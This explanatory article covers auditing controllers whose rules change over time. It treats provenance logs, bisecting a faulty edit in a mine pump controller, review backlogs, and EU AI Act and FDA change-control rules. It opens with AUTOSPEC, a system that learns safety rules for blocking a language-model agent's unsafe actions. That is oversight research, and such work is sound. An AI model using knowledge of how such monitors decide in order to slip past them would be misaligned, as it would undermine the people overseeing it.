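In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed adapted rules to people. Their system maintains safety rules that decide whether to block a language-model agent's actions, such as running code or moving a household robot. It starts with expert-written rules and past sessions that people have labeled safe or unsafe. When the rules block a safe session or miss an unsafe one, ILASP, the learning program used in the shield repairs, looks for conditions that separate the two kinds of mistake. The system uses these conditions to generate candidate edits that add an exception, a condition or a new rule, or drop a condition, and it keeps the edit that scores best.

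The edits improved the rules considerably. On sessions set aside for testing, the learned rules had F1 scores of 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots. F1 combines missed dangers and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. The paper reports a higher headline figure for robots, 0.93, but the error counts behind it imply 52 unsafe sessions, which is every unsafe robot session in the data, not just those set aside for testing. The test sessions were a random sample of the same data, so the scores don't measure how well the rules work when conditions change.

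For the reader study, Ma and colleagues recruited ten people with more than a year's experience building or deploying machine-learning systems. Each participant reviewed four sessions, two from each domain. For each session, they saw what the agent had done, whether it was actually safe, and two explanations: the learned rule and the reasoning of a language model that had classified the session. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

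| | Learned rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding the decision | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Ease of modifying the system to improve it | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deploying it | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Participants preferred the rules in 101 of the 120 comparisons and rated both options equally in the other 19. The gap was widest for ease of modification. Participants could propose exact changes to a rule but doubted that rewording the classifier's instructions would have only the intended effect. This is evidence that people want something they can edit as well as a readable explanation.

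The study is weaker evidence that participants understood the rules. They didn't have to predict what a rule would do in a new session, and they already knew the right answer, so they could judge the decision without using the explanation. The 120 comparisons also come from only ten people. A score of 4.97 across 40 ratings means that all but one must have been a 5, so the ratings were too close to the maximum to show whether some rules were harder to read than others.

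The study also doesn't show how adaptation affected readability. Ma and colleagues left out the original expert rules because those are the system's input and have the same symbolic form. That makes sense for someone choosing between rules and a classifier, but comparing the expert rules with the learned ones would have shown whether the added exceptions and conditions made the rules harder to follow. The paper lists the number of rules and conditions among its measures, but its results tables report neither.

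### Testing whether readers keep up with an edit

Testing whether readers still understand a controller after its rules change would need a different study design. Suppose participants learn the pump's three-line list until they can predict its action in all eight combinations of water, methane and tariff. The experimenter then adds "high tariff: off" at the top. One group gets no notice, another sees the new list, and a third sees the new line highlighted with the reason for it. All three groups then predict what the pump will do and say why.

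The experimenter should score changed and unchanged situations separately, because an overall score would largely hide whether participants noticed the edit. Participants who never noticed it would still predict the right action in seven of the eight situations, or 88 per cent, and would be wrong only about high water with clean air and expensive electricity. If that situation made up 2 per cent of the questions, as it might in a realistic sample of nights, they would score 98 per cent.

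Asking for reasons would reveal more. The same participants would name the correct line in only four of the eight situations, because the tariff line now decides the other four. Participants who saw the highlighted line might make the opposite mistake and expect changes in situations that the edit didn't affect.

The design also needs a group that has seen only the new list. If this group predicts the pump's behavior correctly and the experienced participants don't, the new rules are readable enough, and the experienced participants' errors come from what they had learned before.

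## Provenance records and how to debug with them

A reader study can show whether people understand the current rules, but someone investigating a decision made six weeks ago also needs the rules, inputs and memory the controller had at the time, and the reason for every edit since the last version known to be good. A provenance record can hold all of this in two linked logs.

### A decision log and a change log

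The decision log records each action the controller takes, and the change log records each edit to the rules, whether by a person or a program. Suppose the pump controller now smooths its input by averaging the latest readings from each sensor once a minute. It then applies the usual three-line priority list to the averages, with the methane rule first. Water counts as high when its average reaches 10 units. One night the water rises steadily by 0.1 units a minute for over an hour. At 03:10 the water sensor reads 11 units, but the pump is still off.

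| Decision log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 03:10 |
| Inputs | Water 11.0 units, methane 0.0 per cent |
| Rule version | 164 |
| Internal state | Last 60 readings from each sensor; average water level 8.05 |
| Rule fired | "Otherwise: off" |
| Action | Pump off |

The cause is an edit from some weeks earlier, although the investigators don't know that yet.

| Change log | Entry for edit 137 |
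|---|---|
| Trigger | The pump switched on and off 40 times in one night |
| Evidence | The switching record for that night |
| Proposer | An automatic tuning program |
| Old and new rule | Average the last 5 readings; average the last 60 readings |
| Tests | Replay of one week: fewer switches, no flooding |
| Approver | The day engineer |
| Rollback point | Version 136 |

The version number links the two logs. Each edit raises it by one, so edit 137 turns version 136 into version 137. Matching the logs by time alone would be less reliable, because an edit may take effect some seconds after it is logged.

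The decision log needs both the raw reading of 11 and the internal state, here the average of 8.05. The average alone would make the decision look correct, and nobody could explain the decision from the reading alone. TAPA's stored records of earlier conditions, programs and outcomes would serve as a partial change log.

### The same records in a standard vocabulary

Different programs may write the two logs, and an outside auditor may have to read both. The W3C standard *PROV-DM* (2013) offers a common vocabulary. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened.

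| | The decision at 03:10 | Edit 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Choosing a command | Changing the smoothing |
| Entities used | New and stored sensor readings, rule version 164 | Rule version 136, the switching record |
| Entities generated | The command "off", the updated memory | Rule version 137 |
| Agent | The controller, on behalf of the mine's operator | The tuning program, on behalf of the day engineer |

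A chain of 27 revisions connects version 137 to version 164. Each version is a separate entity, much as W3C's provenance standard treats a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge as two entities. The standard calls the rules an agent follows during an activity a *plan*. Because plans may change, they are also entities with their own provenance. An auditor can therefore trace a command to the rules behind it, and those rules to whoever changed them. When one agent acts on behalf of another, the second keeps some of the responsibility, so the engineer stays in the record along with the tuning program.

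A record that an activity used an entity doesn't show that the entity affected the result. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. The standard lets whoever writes the record decide when one thing derives from another. Database researchers have more precise definitions of derivation.

### Which records were enough to produce an action

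Suppose that on another night two rules require the pump to be off. Rule 1 applies if a methane reading is above the limit and a second one confirms it. Rule 2 applies if the electricity tariff is high. Only one of the mine's two methane sensors gives a reading above the limit. Call that reading $a$ and the record of the high tariff $t$. The programmer forgot to require that the confirming reading come from the other sensor, so $a$ satisfies both conditions of rule 1.

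Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, define a *witness* as a set of input records that is sufficient for a given result. *Why-provenance* lists the witnesses, which here are

$$\{\{a\}, \{t\}\}$$

Either record alone keeps the pump off, so correcting a wrong tariff would not start it. A log that lists only the first matching rule in a priority list would not show this.

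*How-provenance* also shows how the rules combined the records. It multiplies records that a rule used together and adds the alternatives:

$$a \cdot a + t = a^2 + t$$

The square shows that the programmer mistakenly let one reading confirm itself. Why-provenance can't show this because a set lists each record only once. Readers can also use the formula to test whether the action would still follow if a record were false. They substitute 0 for each false record and 1 for each true one, and the action still follows if the total is above 0.

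Both kinds of provenance depend on how the rules are written. Cheney and colleagues compare two queries that always return the same results, although one unnecessarily looks up the same table a second time. The redundant query has an extra witness, which contains an unneeded record. The difference disappears if one keeps only minimal witnesses, those that contain no smaller witness. This is useful for a controller that relearns its rules. If an edit changes the wording of a rule but not its behaviour, the full provenance may change, but the minimal witnesses stay the same for the kinds of query this result covers.

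### Treating the rules as data

The complaint is that the pump didn't start at 03:10. The rule that fired was "Otherwise: off", which nobody has edited since installation. An engineer needs to know what would have made the high-water rule apply instead.

*Automated Bug Removal for Software-Defined Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) answers such questions with *meta-provenance*. In a software-defined network, a central program tells the switches where to send traffic. In the paper's main example, an operator adds a second web server behind switch 3. She copies an existing rule and changes its output, but forgets to change the condition "switch is 2" to "switch is 3", so the new server receives no requests.

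Ordinary provenance traces results back to data and takes the program as fixed. Meta-provenance also treats the program as data. It records every constant, comparison and condition, and a separate set of rules describes how the programming language combines these records to produce a result. The missing entry in switch 3's table can then be traced to the constant 2 in the copied rule, which would have worked with a 3 instead.

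There are infinitely many ways to change a program, so the search tries the likeliest fixes first. It favors changing a constant over writing a new rule, because studies of real bugs show that most fixes change only existing parts of the program. If either of two rules could produce the missing result, the search treats them as separate candidates, so it doesn't repair both needlessly. If one rule has several unmet conditions, a solver looks for values that satisfy them all together.

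A candidate repair may fix the reported problem but break something else. The system therefore replays recorded traffic through each repaired program and compares the distribution of traffic across hosts with the original distribution. It rejects a candidate if a statistical test finds a significant difference.

Wu and colleagues recreated five faults on an emulated campus network with at least 19 routers and 259 hosts. Four of the faults came from published networking papers, and the fifth was a common type of copying error.

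| Stage | Candidate repairs |
|---|---|
| Generated | 54 |
| Fixed the reported problem | 48 |
| Fixed it but had significant side effects | 34 |
| Left for the operator | 14 (two or three per fault) |

About 70 per cent of the repairs that fixed the original symptom caused problems elsewhere. One sent web requests to the new server, as intended, but also sent web requests to a server that only looks up addresses. These repairs came from a program that lists every small change, and people's repairs may well do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to accept an edit just because it fixes the reported problem.

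The replay test did not separate the last two candidate fixes for the copying error, because both disturbed the traffic by the same small amount. One corrected the constant. The other left the faulty rule in place and added a table entry by hand, and the system listed it first because it was simpler. An operator who accepted the top suggestion would have restored the traffic without fixing the bug.

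Generating the candidates took less than 25 seconds for each fault. Testing the nine candidates for the copying error took about two minutes one at a time but about 40 seconds together, because the system then ran their shared parts only once. Record-keeping reduced the number of packets the controller could process per second by 9.8 per cent. With the busier of two traffic samples, the log grew by 20.2 megabytes a second at each switch, or about 73 gigabytes an hour. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping perhaps an hour's worth. They don't expect the method to find faults that need several new rules or changes in many places.

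For the pump, the same approach would produce at least two small candidate fixes, lowering the high-water mark from 10 to 8 or averaging no more than 21 readings. Either one starts the pump by 03:10. Replaying old readings would show that the lower mark also starts it earlier on ordinary nights. The engineers would still have to search the change log to find out who lengthened the average and why.

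### From a bad decision to the edit behind it

The first step is to find the decision. For a complaint such as "the pump was late last night", an engineer can query the decision log for every minute when the raw water reading was at least 10, there was no methane, and the command was "off".

The engineers then replay the decision by running version 164 on the stored readings. It should give "off" again. If it gives "on", the record lacks something the controller used, and they need to find out what before they can tell whether a rule is at fault.

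Next, they list the rules that mattered by changing one thing at a time. With the methane rule removed, the pump still stays off. With the water average raised to 10, the pump starts. The fault therefore lies in how the controller arrived at an average of 8.05. (This method misses cases with two sufficient causes, like the methane reading and the tariff, because removing either one changes nothing. The list of witnesses would show both.)

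Sometimes only one edit has touched the suspect rule, and the engineers can find it in the change log. But suppose that version 100 was known to work and that many of the 64 edits since then have adjusted the sensors, the averages or the code they share. The engineers can then find the faulty edit by binary search. They replay the middle version, keep the half of the edits that must contain the fault, and repeat.

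| Replay | Version tested | Pump on by 03:10? | Edits still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | Yes | 32 |
| 2 | 148 | No | 16 |
| 3 | 140 | No | 8 |
| 4 | 136 | Yes | 4 |
| 5 | 138 | No | 2 |
| 6 | 137 | No | 1 |

Version 136 works and version 137 doesn't, so edit 137 introduced the fault. Finding the faulty edit among $n$ edits takes about $\log_2 n$ replays, so 1,000 edits would take 10.

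Each replay has to start early enough to rebuild the controller's memory. Each version must compute its own average from the raw readings of at least the preceding hour. If the engineers copied the stored average of 8.05 into each one, every version would leave the pump off, including version 100.

The stored readings also come from a night when the pump stayed off. Version 136 would have started it at 03:02, when the water reached 10.2 units, and every later reading would have been lower. Replay can find the first minute at which two versions act differently, but the engineers need a simulation to find out how the water level would have changed after that.

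Finally, they check what else edit 137 affected. They can replay old readings through versions 136 and 137 and list every decision that differs, but this covers only situations that have already occurred. They can also follow recorded links between the parts of the system. *The Role of Models and Megamodels at Runtime* (Vogel, Seibel and Giese, 2011) proposes storing such links explicitly, for example between a goal and the component that meets it. A program can then trace them from any change to everything that depends on it, and limit computationally intensive checks to the links engineers have marked as critical.

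In the mine, the smoothing setting links to both the water average and the methane average. If gas suddenly arrives at 1.5 per cent and the limit is 1.0, an average over 5 readings passes the limit at the fourth high reading, while an average over 60 passes it at the 41st. The complaint was about a late start, but edit 137 also leaves a running pump on for about 40 minutes in explosive gas, so undoing it is urgent. Rolling the whole controller back to version 136 would also remove the 27 later edits, so the engineers may prefer a new edit that restores the old setting and has its own tests.

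### When halving gives the wrong answer

Halving relies on deterministic replay, meaning that the same version and inputs always give the same result, and on the fault persisting in every version after the edit that introduced it.

A controller that makes random choices or calls a language model breaks the first condition unless the log keeps the random numbers or the model's replies. If each replay has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a version, the chance that all six are right is $0.9^6$, or 53 per cent. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises it to about 84 per cent but takes 18 replays.

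Edits that interact can violate the second condition. Suppose instead that edit 130 had lengthened the average, edit 132 had added a backup rule that starts the pump at a raw reading of 11, and edit 150 had removed the backup as redundant. The fault then exists in versions 130 and 131, disappears in version 132, and returns in version 150. The first replay tests version 132, which works, so the search moves to the later edits and ends at edit 150. If edit 133 had added the backup rule instead, version 132 would have failed and the search would have ended at edit 130. Edits 130 and 150 both contribute to the fault, but the search finds only one of them, depending on whether the first version it tests includes the backup rule.

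Two edits can also cause a fault, even a persistent one, that neither would cause alone. Suppose that in the original history, the controller used raw methane readings until edit 112 put them through the smoothing code because a noisy sensor kept stopping the pump.

| | Without edit 112 | With edit 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Without edit 137 | Pump stops at the 1st high methane reading | 4th |
| With edit 137 | 1st | 41st |

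The 40-minute delay occurs only when edits 112 and 137 are both in place. A search through the versions ends at edit 137 because that edit was made later. If the edits had been made in the opposite order, the same search would have ended at edit 112. Testing each edit separately on version 100 would not reproduce the 40-minute delay.

The engineers can run a second search to find the edit that combines with edit 137 to cause the long delay. They apply edit 137 to version 100, where it causes no such delay, and to version 136, where it does. Repeatedly halving the 36 edits in between identifies edit 112 in at most six more replays, whereas checking every pair among the 64 edits would take 2,016. This search works only if edit 137 still makes sense when applied to older versions.

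### Asking questions of a stored history

Some self-adaptive systems keep a *runtime model*, a continually updated description of their own state, and a few also keep its history. In *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues tested this on a simulated system that copies data between servers. At each step, the system estimates how well it is meeting its goals of high reliability and low energy use, then picks one of two network layouts. The researchers stored each step's estimates, choices and expected rewards in a database that can be queried by time.

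Parra-Ullauri and colleagues used a test query to find decisions that seemed bad at first but turned out well. The query found 29 in 2,000 steps. In one case, the estimated reliability fell from 0.852 at step 719 to 0.841 at the next step, then rose to 0.935 and 0.943. They suggest showing such cases to worried users as evidence that the system plans ahead.

The query's matches are weak evidence that the decision caused the recovery, even though the database returns them correctly. As printed, the query requires only one later estimate above the starting value, so random variation could produce a match. It also leaves out decisions that looked bad and stayed bad, and it doesn't compare the chosen layout with the other one.

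Searching the full history took a median of 162 milliseconds, and the time grew with the length of the run. When the researchers specified in advance which events to mark, the median fell to 12 milliseconds.

| | No history | Full search | Events marked in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median query time | – | 162 ms | 12 ms |
| Storage for 2,000 steps | – | 5 MB | 14 MB |
| Total run time | 37.5 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 38.4 minutes |

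A plain decision log takes less space. If a controller makes 10 decisions a second and each entry takes 200 bytes, the log grows by

$$10 \times 200 \times 86{,}400 \approx 173 \text{ million bytes a day}$$

or 173 megabytes, which is about 63 gigabytes a year. At 5 megabytes for 2,000 steps, the database above would need about 2.2 gigabytes a day at the same rate. Internal state can also dominate the total. The evolved robot program with 608 numbers in memory would need about 2.1 gigabytes a day for those numbers alone, at 4 bytes each. A deterministic controller can avoid this by saving its full memory once an hour and storing only the inputs in between, since replay can reconstruct the rest.

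Deleting data that no query will need also saves space. Sakizloglou, Ghahremani and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History*, use the queries to calculate what can be deleted. Their example checks whether hospital patients with sepsis receive antibiotics within an hour, so their program can discard an item one hour after it leaves the model. On their largest set of simulated records, this reduced peak memory use from 1,544 megabytes to 33.

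This works well for a monitor with a fixed list of questions. Sakizloglou and colleagues note that it may be better to keep everything when the questions change often. Debugging is such a case, because nobody knew before 14 March that they would need an hour of raw water readings. A mine could delete old items from the model in memory but keep the raw decision log on disk, where a year of entries at one per minute takes only about 105 megabytes.

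### What a complete-looking record can miss

If an operator stops a pump with a wall switch, a log that records only the controller's commands will still show the pump as "on." Measuring whether the motor is running would reveal the discrepancy.

Unrecorded state is harder to notice. For example, a log that left out the 1983 pump's "draining" bit could show the same inputs on two nights but opposite commands, with no explanation. Engineers can look for these gaps by replaying each day's decisions from the log and counting those that come out differently. Replaying catches missing information only if that information changed an action that day.

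People can also alter a log. One defence is to store in each entry a fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. Somebody who controls the whole log can recompute them all, so an outsider needs to keep a recent copy of the latest fingerprint. Even an unaltered log may contain entries that were false when written, so an auditor should treat each entry as a claim by whoever made it. According to the documentation for prov, a software library for PROV records, two people can make conflicting statements about the same thing and both are valid PROV.

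A provenance record can be complete and accurate even when the decision it describes was bad. The record for edit 137 correctly showed that the pump had switched 40 times in a night, the tuning program had proposed a longer average, the replay had shown no flooding, and the day engineer had approved the change. But the replay used readings from a dry week. A 60-reading average lags only 0.3 units behind the true level when the water rises by 0.01 units a minute, but 3 units behind when it rises ten times as fast. Truth maintenance could have raised an alarm on the first wet night, but only if somebody had recorded the assumption that water rises slowly. An investigator can still discover the weakness if the change log stores the readings used in the test, but a log that stores only the word "passed" won't show that the edit was tested only in dry weather.

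## How fast rules can change before audit falls behind

The day engineer approved edit 137 without noticing that its test used readings from a dry week. The engineer might have caught this by studying the readings for half an hour, but a tuning program can produce edits too quickly for an engineer to spend that long on each.

### Edits against reviewer hours

Suppose a controller makes $\lambda$ edits a day, each review takes $r$ hours, and reviewers have $H$ hours a day. They can review $H/r$ edits a day. If the controller makes more than that, the backlog after $t$ days is

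$$B(t) = \left(\lambda - \frac{H}{r}\right)t$$

Suppose the mine's controller makes 12 edits a day and each takes 30 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 6 hours a day. If the engineer has only 4 hours, she can review 8 edits, so the backlog grows by 4 edits a day and reaches 120 after 30 days.

The backlog causes different problems depending on when edits take effect. If they wait for approval, the controller runs only reviewed rules, but the edit the reviewer approves on day 30 responds to conditions on day 20. If edits take effect immediately, 120 unreviewed edits are running on day 30, and she is checking version 240 while version 360 runs the pump. If she finds a fault in edit 240, reverting to version 239 would also undo the 120 later edits.

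Even when reviewers keep up, some edits run before they are reviewed. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of unreviewed edits equals the rate of edits multiplied by the average review delay. With 12 edits a day and an average delay of half a day, 6 unreviewed edits are running on average.

Reviewers also need spare capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average number of edits waiting or under review is $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of review capacity in use. The average is 1 edit at 50 per cent of capacity, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent. Edits to a controller probably bunch more than this model assumes, because one change in the mine can make many rules out of date at once.

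Half an hour is also far too short to audit some edits. Adding a rule at the top of a list of 100 could require checking 6,500 supporting beliefs. At a minute each, that would take the engineer 108 hours, or 27 days at four hours a day.

### Six ways to catch up

The backlog will stop growing if no more than 8 edits a day need review, if the engineer spends no more than 20 minutes on each edit, or if the engineer has 2 more hours a day for review. The measures below mostly reduce the number of edits or the time each one takes to review.

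| Measure | Adaptivity lost | What an auditor can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges approved in advance | Changes outside the range have to wait | Every setting stayed within a range that someone had judged safe |
| Batching: review each day's net change | Up to a day's delay if edits wait for the review, none if they don't | Someone reviewed the rules in force at the end of each day |
| Review by severity | Severe edits wait, minor ones don't | Someone reviewed every edit classed as severe |
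| Automatic regression tests | Edits that fail a test, including some good ones | Which tests each version passed |
| Verified fallback controller | Freedom to act close to danger | The fallback's guarantees held whatever the adaptive rules did |
| Freezing the rules | All adaptation until review catches up | Exactly which rules ran and, eventually, that someone reviewed them all |

Approved ranges save the most time in this example. If 9 of the 12 daily edits fall within limits approved in advance, the other 3 take 1.5 hours to review. The remaining 2.5 hours are enough to review 5 more edits a day, which would clear the backlog of 120 in 24 days. If approving the ranges takes 40 hours, the 4.5 hours saved each day would make up for that in about nine days.

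Reviewing edits in batches saves time when several edits affect the same settings. If the day's 12 edits all adjust the same five settings, the engineer can review five net changes in 2.5 hours. But if the program deletes the methane rule at 02:00 and restores it at 04:00, there is no net change, even though the pump ran for two hours without the rule. An auditor would need the change log to see this.

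**Review by severity** relies on classifying edits correctly. Edit 137 changed only a smoothing setting and could easily have counted as minor, yet it delayed the response to methane by about 40 minutes. Spot checks can show how often this happens. If the engineer checks 30 minor edits at random and finds no faults, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 10 per cent of minor edits are faulty. With ten minor edits a day, there could still be nearly one faulty edit every day.

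Regression tests replay stored cases after each edit and flag any result that has changed. If the engineer no longer has to replay cases herself and each review drops to 15 minutes, reviewing 12 edits takes 3 hours. The tests also flag intended changes. For example, a stored case that expects the pump to be off at 9 units of water will fail when someone deliberately lowers the high-water mark to 8, and a person then has to decide whether the edit or the test is wrong.

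**A fallback controller** is a simple, fixed controller that takes over when a monitor detects that the system is leaving the region where the adaptive rules may act. For the pump, it could be the three-line priority list with methane first. Engineers verify the fallback and the monitor once. After that, edits to the adaptive rules can't break the guarantees the fallback protects, so those edits need much less review.

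In the simulated mine of Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, the pump has to stay off during methane spells, and the water can rise by 8 units during an average spell. The fallback must therefore take over by the time the water reaches 10 of the sump's 18 units. Engineers can verify that the fallback always obeys the methane rule, but not that it always prevents a flood, because a spell may last longer than average.

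The fallback also needs its own inputs. If it used the averages that edit 137 had slowed down, it would respond to methane just as late. It should take its readings directly from the sensors, through code that the tuning program can't edit.

The engineer could clear the backlog in 15 days by freezing the rules. In the meantime, the pump would run either on the current version, which includes 120 unreviewed edits, or on version 240, which lacks the last ten days of adaptation. A less drastic option is to cap the number of unreviewed edits. The controller would reach a cap of 16 after four days and could then make only 8 edits a day, which is as many as she can review.

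### When small permitted changes add up

Suppose reviewers approve in advance any edit that moves the methane limit by at most 0.05 percentage points. Ten upward edits in a row would raise the limit from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent without breaking that condition. A second condition, on the total change since the last reviewed version, prevents this:

$$|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}| \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\theta_t - \theta_{\text{rev}}| \le D$$

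Here $\theta_t$ is the setting after edit $t$, and $\theta_{\text{rev}}$ is its value in the last version that a person reviewed. If $d$ is 0.05 and $D$ is 0.2, the methane limit can't go above 1.2 per cent without review. Four upward edits reach that boundary. If each edit is equally likely to go up or down, reaching either boundary takes 16 edits on average, so steady drift triggers review sooner than random variation. Automatic approvals must not reset $\theta_{\text{rev}}$, or the boundary would move along with the setting.

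Limits set separately can still fail in combination. Suppose reviewers allow the high-water mark that starts a pump to vary from 10 to 14 units and, separately, allow the controller to average anywhere from 5 to 21 one-minute readings. If the water rises by 0.5 units a minute in a storm, an average over $n$ readings lags $0.5(n-1)/2$ units behind the true level, so the water is that far above the mark when the pump starts.

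| | Average of 5 readings | Average of 21 readings |
|---|---|---|
| High-water mark at 10 | Pump starts at 11 units | Pump starts at 15 units |
| High-water mark at 14 | Pump starts at 15 units | 19 units needed, but the sump holds 18 |

Either change alone leaves 3 units of room, but together they flood the mine. A limit on the controller's behaviour would prevent this. For example, reviewers could require the pump to start by the time the water reaches 15 units in a standard simulated storm, and a program could run that simulation after every edit.

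When the rules themselves change, a program can count the situations in which the current version acts differently from the reviewed one. Suppose a controller has ten yes-or-no inputs, and each edit changes its action in 10 of the 1,024 possible situations. If the edits affect different situations, 30 of them would change the action in 300, or about 29 per cent. A cap of 50 changed situations would allow five such edits and block the sixth. Since some situations are far more dangerous than others, reviewers might also prohibit any unreviewed change to what the pump does when methane is present.

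### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that count as AI. Under a recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, that definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", so the three-line pump program, written by an engineer, would fall outside the Act. But if a learning program or a language model rewrites one of its rules, people no longer define all of them, and the exclusion may no longer apply. Under the recital, the ability to infer is a key characteristic of AI, and a program that works out new rules from sensor data probably has that ability.

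Readable rules don't exempt a system either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, lists symbolic AI and expert systems as a category of technology that assessment bodies may be designated to assess.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. Under the 2026 amendment, software used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A pump controller that saves electricity would probably not qualify for this exclusion, because its failure could flood the mine. If the controller is part of machinery, most of the duties will come from the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add corresponding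 requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* includes events relevant to identifying a possible substantial modification. The appliedAI Institute notes that the EU AI Act doesn't specify which data to record. A log could therefore formally comply and still omit the internal state that an investigator needs.

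CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider and take on the legal duties. CERRE is a research centre, and the paper had input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

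When a system continues to learn, changes that its provider determined in advance, assessed and documented don't count as substantial modifications. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems broad enough to cover a controller that edits its own rules. If the pump's provider had assessed methane limits from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, a move from 1.0 to 1.2 would not count as substantial, but a move to 1.3 would if it affected compliance. Because the assessed range is fixed, it also restricts cumulative change.

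CERRE observes that providers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broader one takes more work at the start but reduces the number of later reassessments, much like approving ranges in advance. Two of its examples show how difficult it can be to judge a change:

- A company lowers the cut-off score in software that selects job applicants, using a setting the vendor provides. The risks may change although the code and training data do not.
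- A hospital's software for estimating surgical risk receives a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Another system uses its scores to set alarm thresholds after surgery, and that system may now perform worse although nobody has changed it.

In the hospital example, the update would probably not count as a substantial modification, so an audit that examined each system separately could miss the problem. The official guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

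The 2026 amendment has been in force since 27 July. It left the logging article and the definition of substantial modification unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Companies that install a controller before the deadline therefore have a large stake in whether its edits to its own rules could count as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

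### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to file a new application for each change the plan describes.

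A manufacturer seeking FDA approval for a hospital alarm that learns its own threshold could state how far the threshold may move, specify the patient records on which it must test each new value, and assess the risk of missed and false alarms. The FDA would then be approving a procedure for changing the alarm as well as its current version, a distinction *OOM-RL II* also draws.

The FDA published an earlier version of this guidance on 4 December 2024 and the later one on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application. The law firm King & Spalding notes that a separate draft from August 2024 applies the same idea to devices without AI. Under that draft, a manufacturer could use a change plan even if people had written every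 rule.

These plans and the EU's exception restrict what may change, but neither limits the number of edits per day. A company could stay within its approved limits and still make more edits than its engineers can follow.

### Whether automatic checks can keep up

Some kinds of audit remain practical when rules change often. A controller that makes 12 edits a day makes 4,380 a year, but a binary search can find the edit that introduced a persistent fault in about 13 replays. Checks before installation can also be fast. At PRISM's typical speed, checking 12 stored rule lists would take about half a minute.

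Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) argue in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that checking can be easier while a system is running. Many variables that could take any value during design then have known values, which leaves fewer states to examine. Suppose the mine's controller has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and 12 of them describe things that rarely change, such as which tunnels are open. A check before installation would have to cover about a million states, but a runtime check with those 12 inputs fixed would have to cover only 256. The controller would need a new check whenever one of the 12 changed.

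*Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) proposes a design in which a learned policy selects actions under a specification that people can edit. The specification has rules for when actions apply, hard constraints that forbid actions, and softer preferences, such as how to balance speed against energy use. Edits that fit the existing format take effect at the next decision, without retraining, and the system records where they came from. The design could reduce the amount of human review, because reviewers could concentrate on the hard constraints and let the preferences change more freely.

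The main objection is that automatic tests check only what someone has specified. For example, proving that a controller met the pump's repaired guarantees would not have revealed that those guarantees allow a flood during a long methane spell. Hard constraints have the same weakness, because a program enforces them even when they are mistaken.

Faster adaptation makes these gaps more serious. Suppose 1 edit in 20 is faulty and the tests catch 90 per cent of the faulty ones. At 12 edits a day, about 22 faulty edits would get through each year. At 1,200 a day, 6 would get through each day, even if the tests kept up. Rerunning the same tests would not help if every run omitted the same conditions.

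Reviewers could therefore do more good by spending some of their time on the tests, constraints and approved ranges. If the day engineer had added a wet week to the replay data and set a limit on how late the pump may start, the tests could have stopped edit 137 and any later edit with the same fault.
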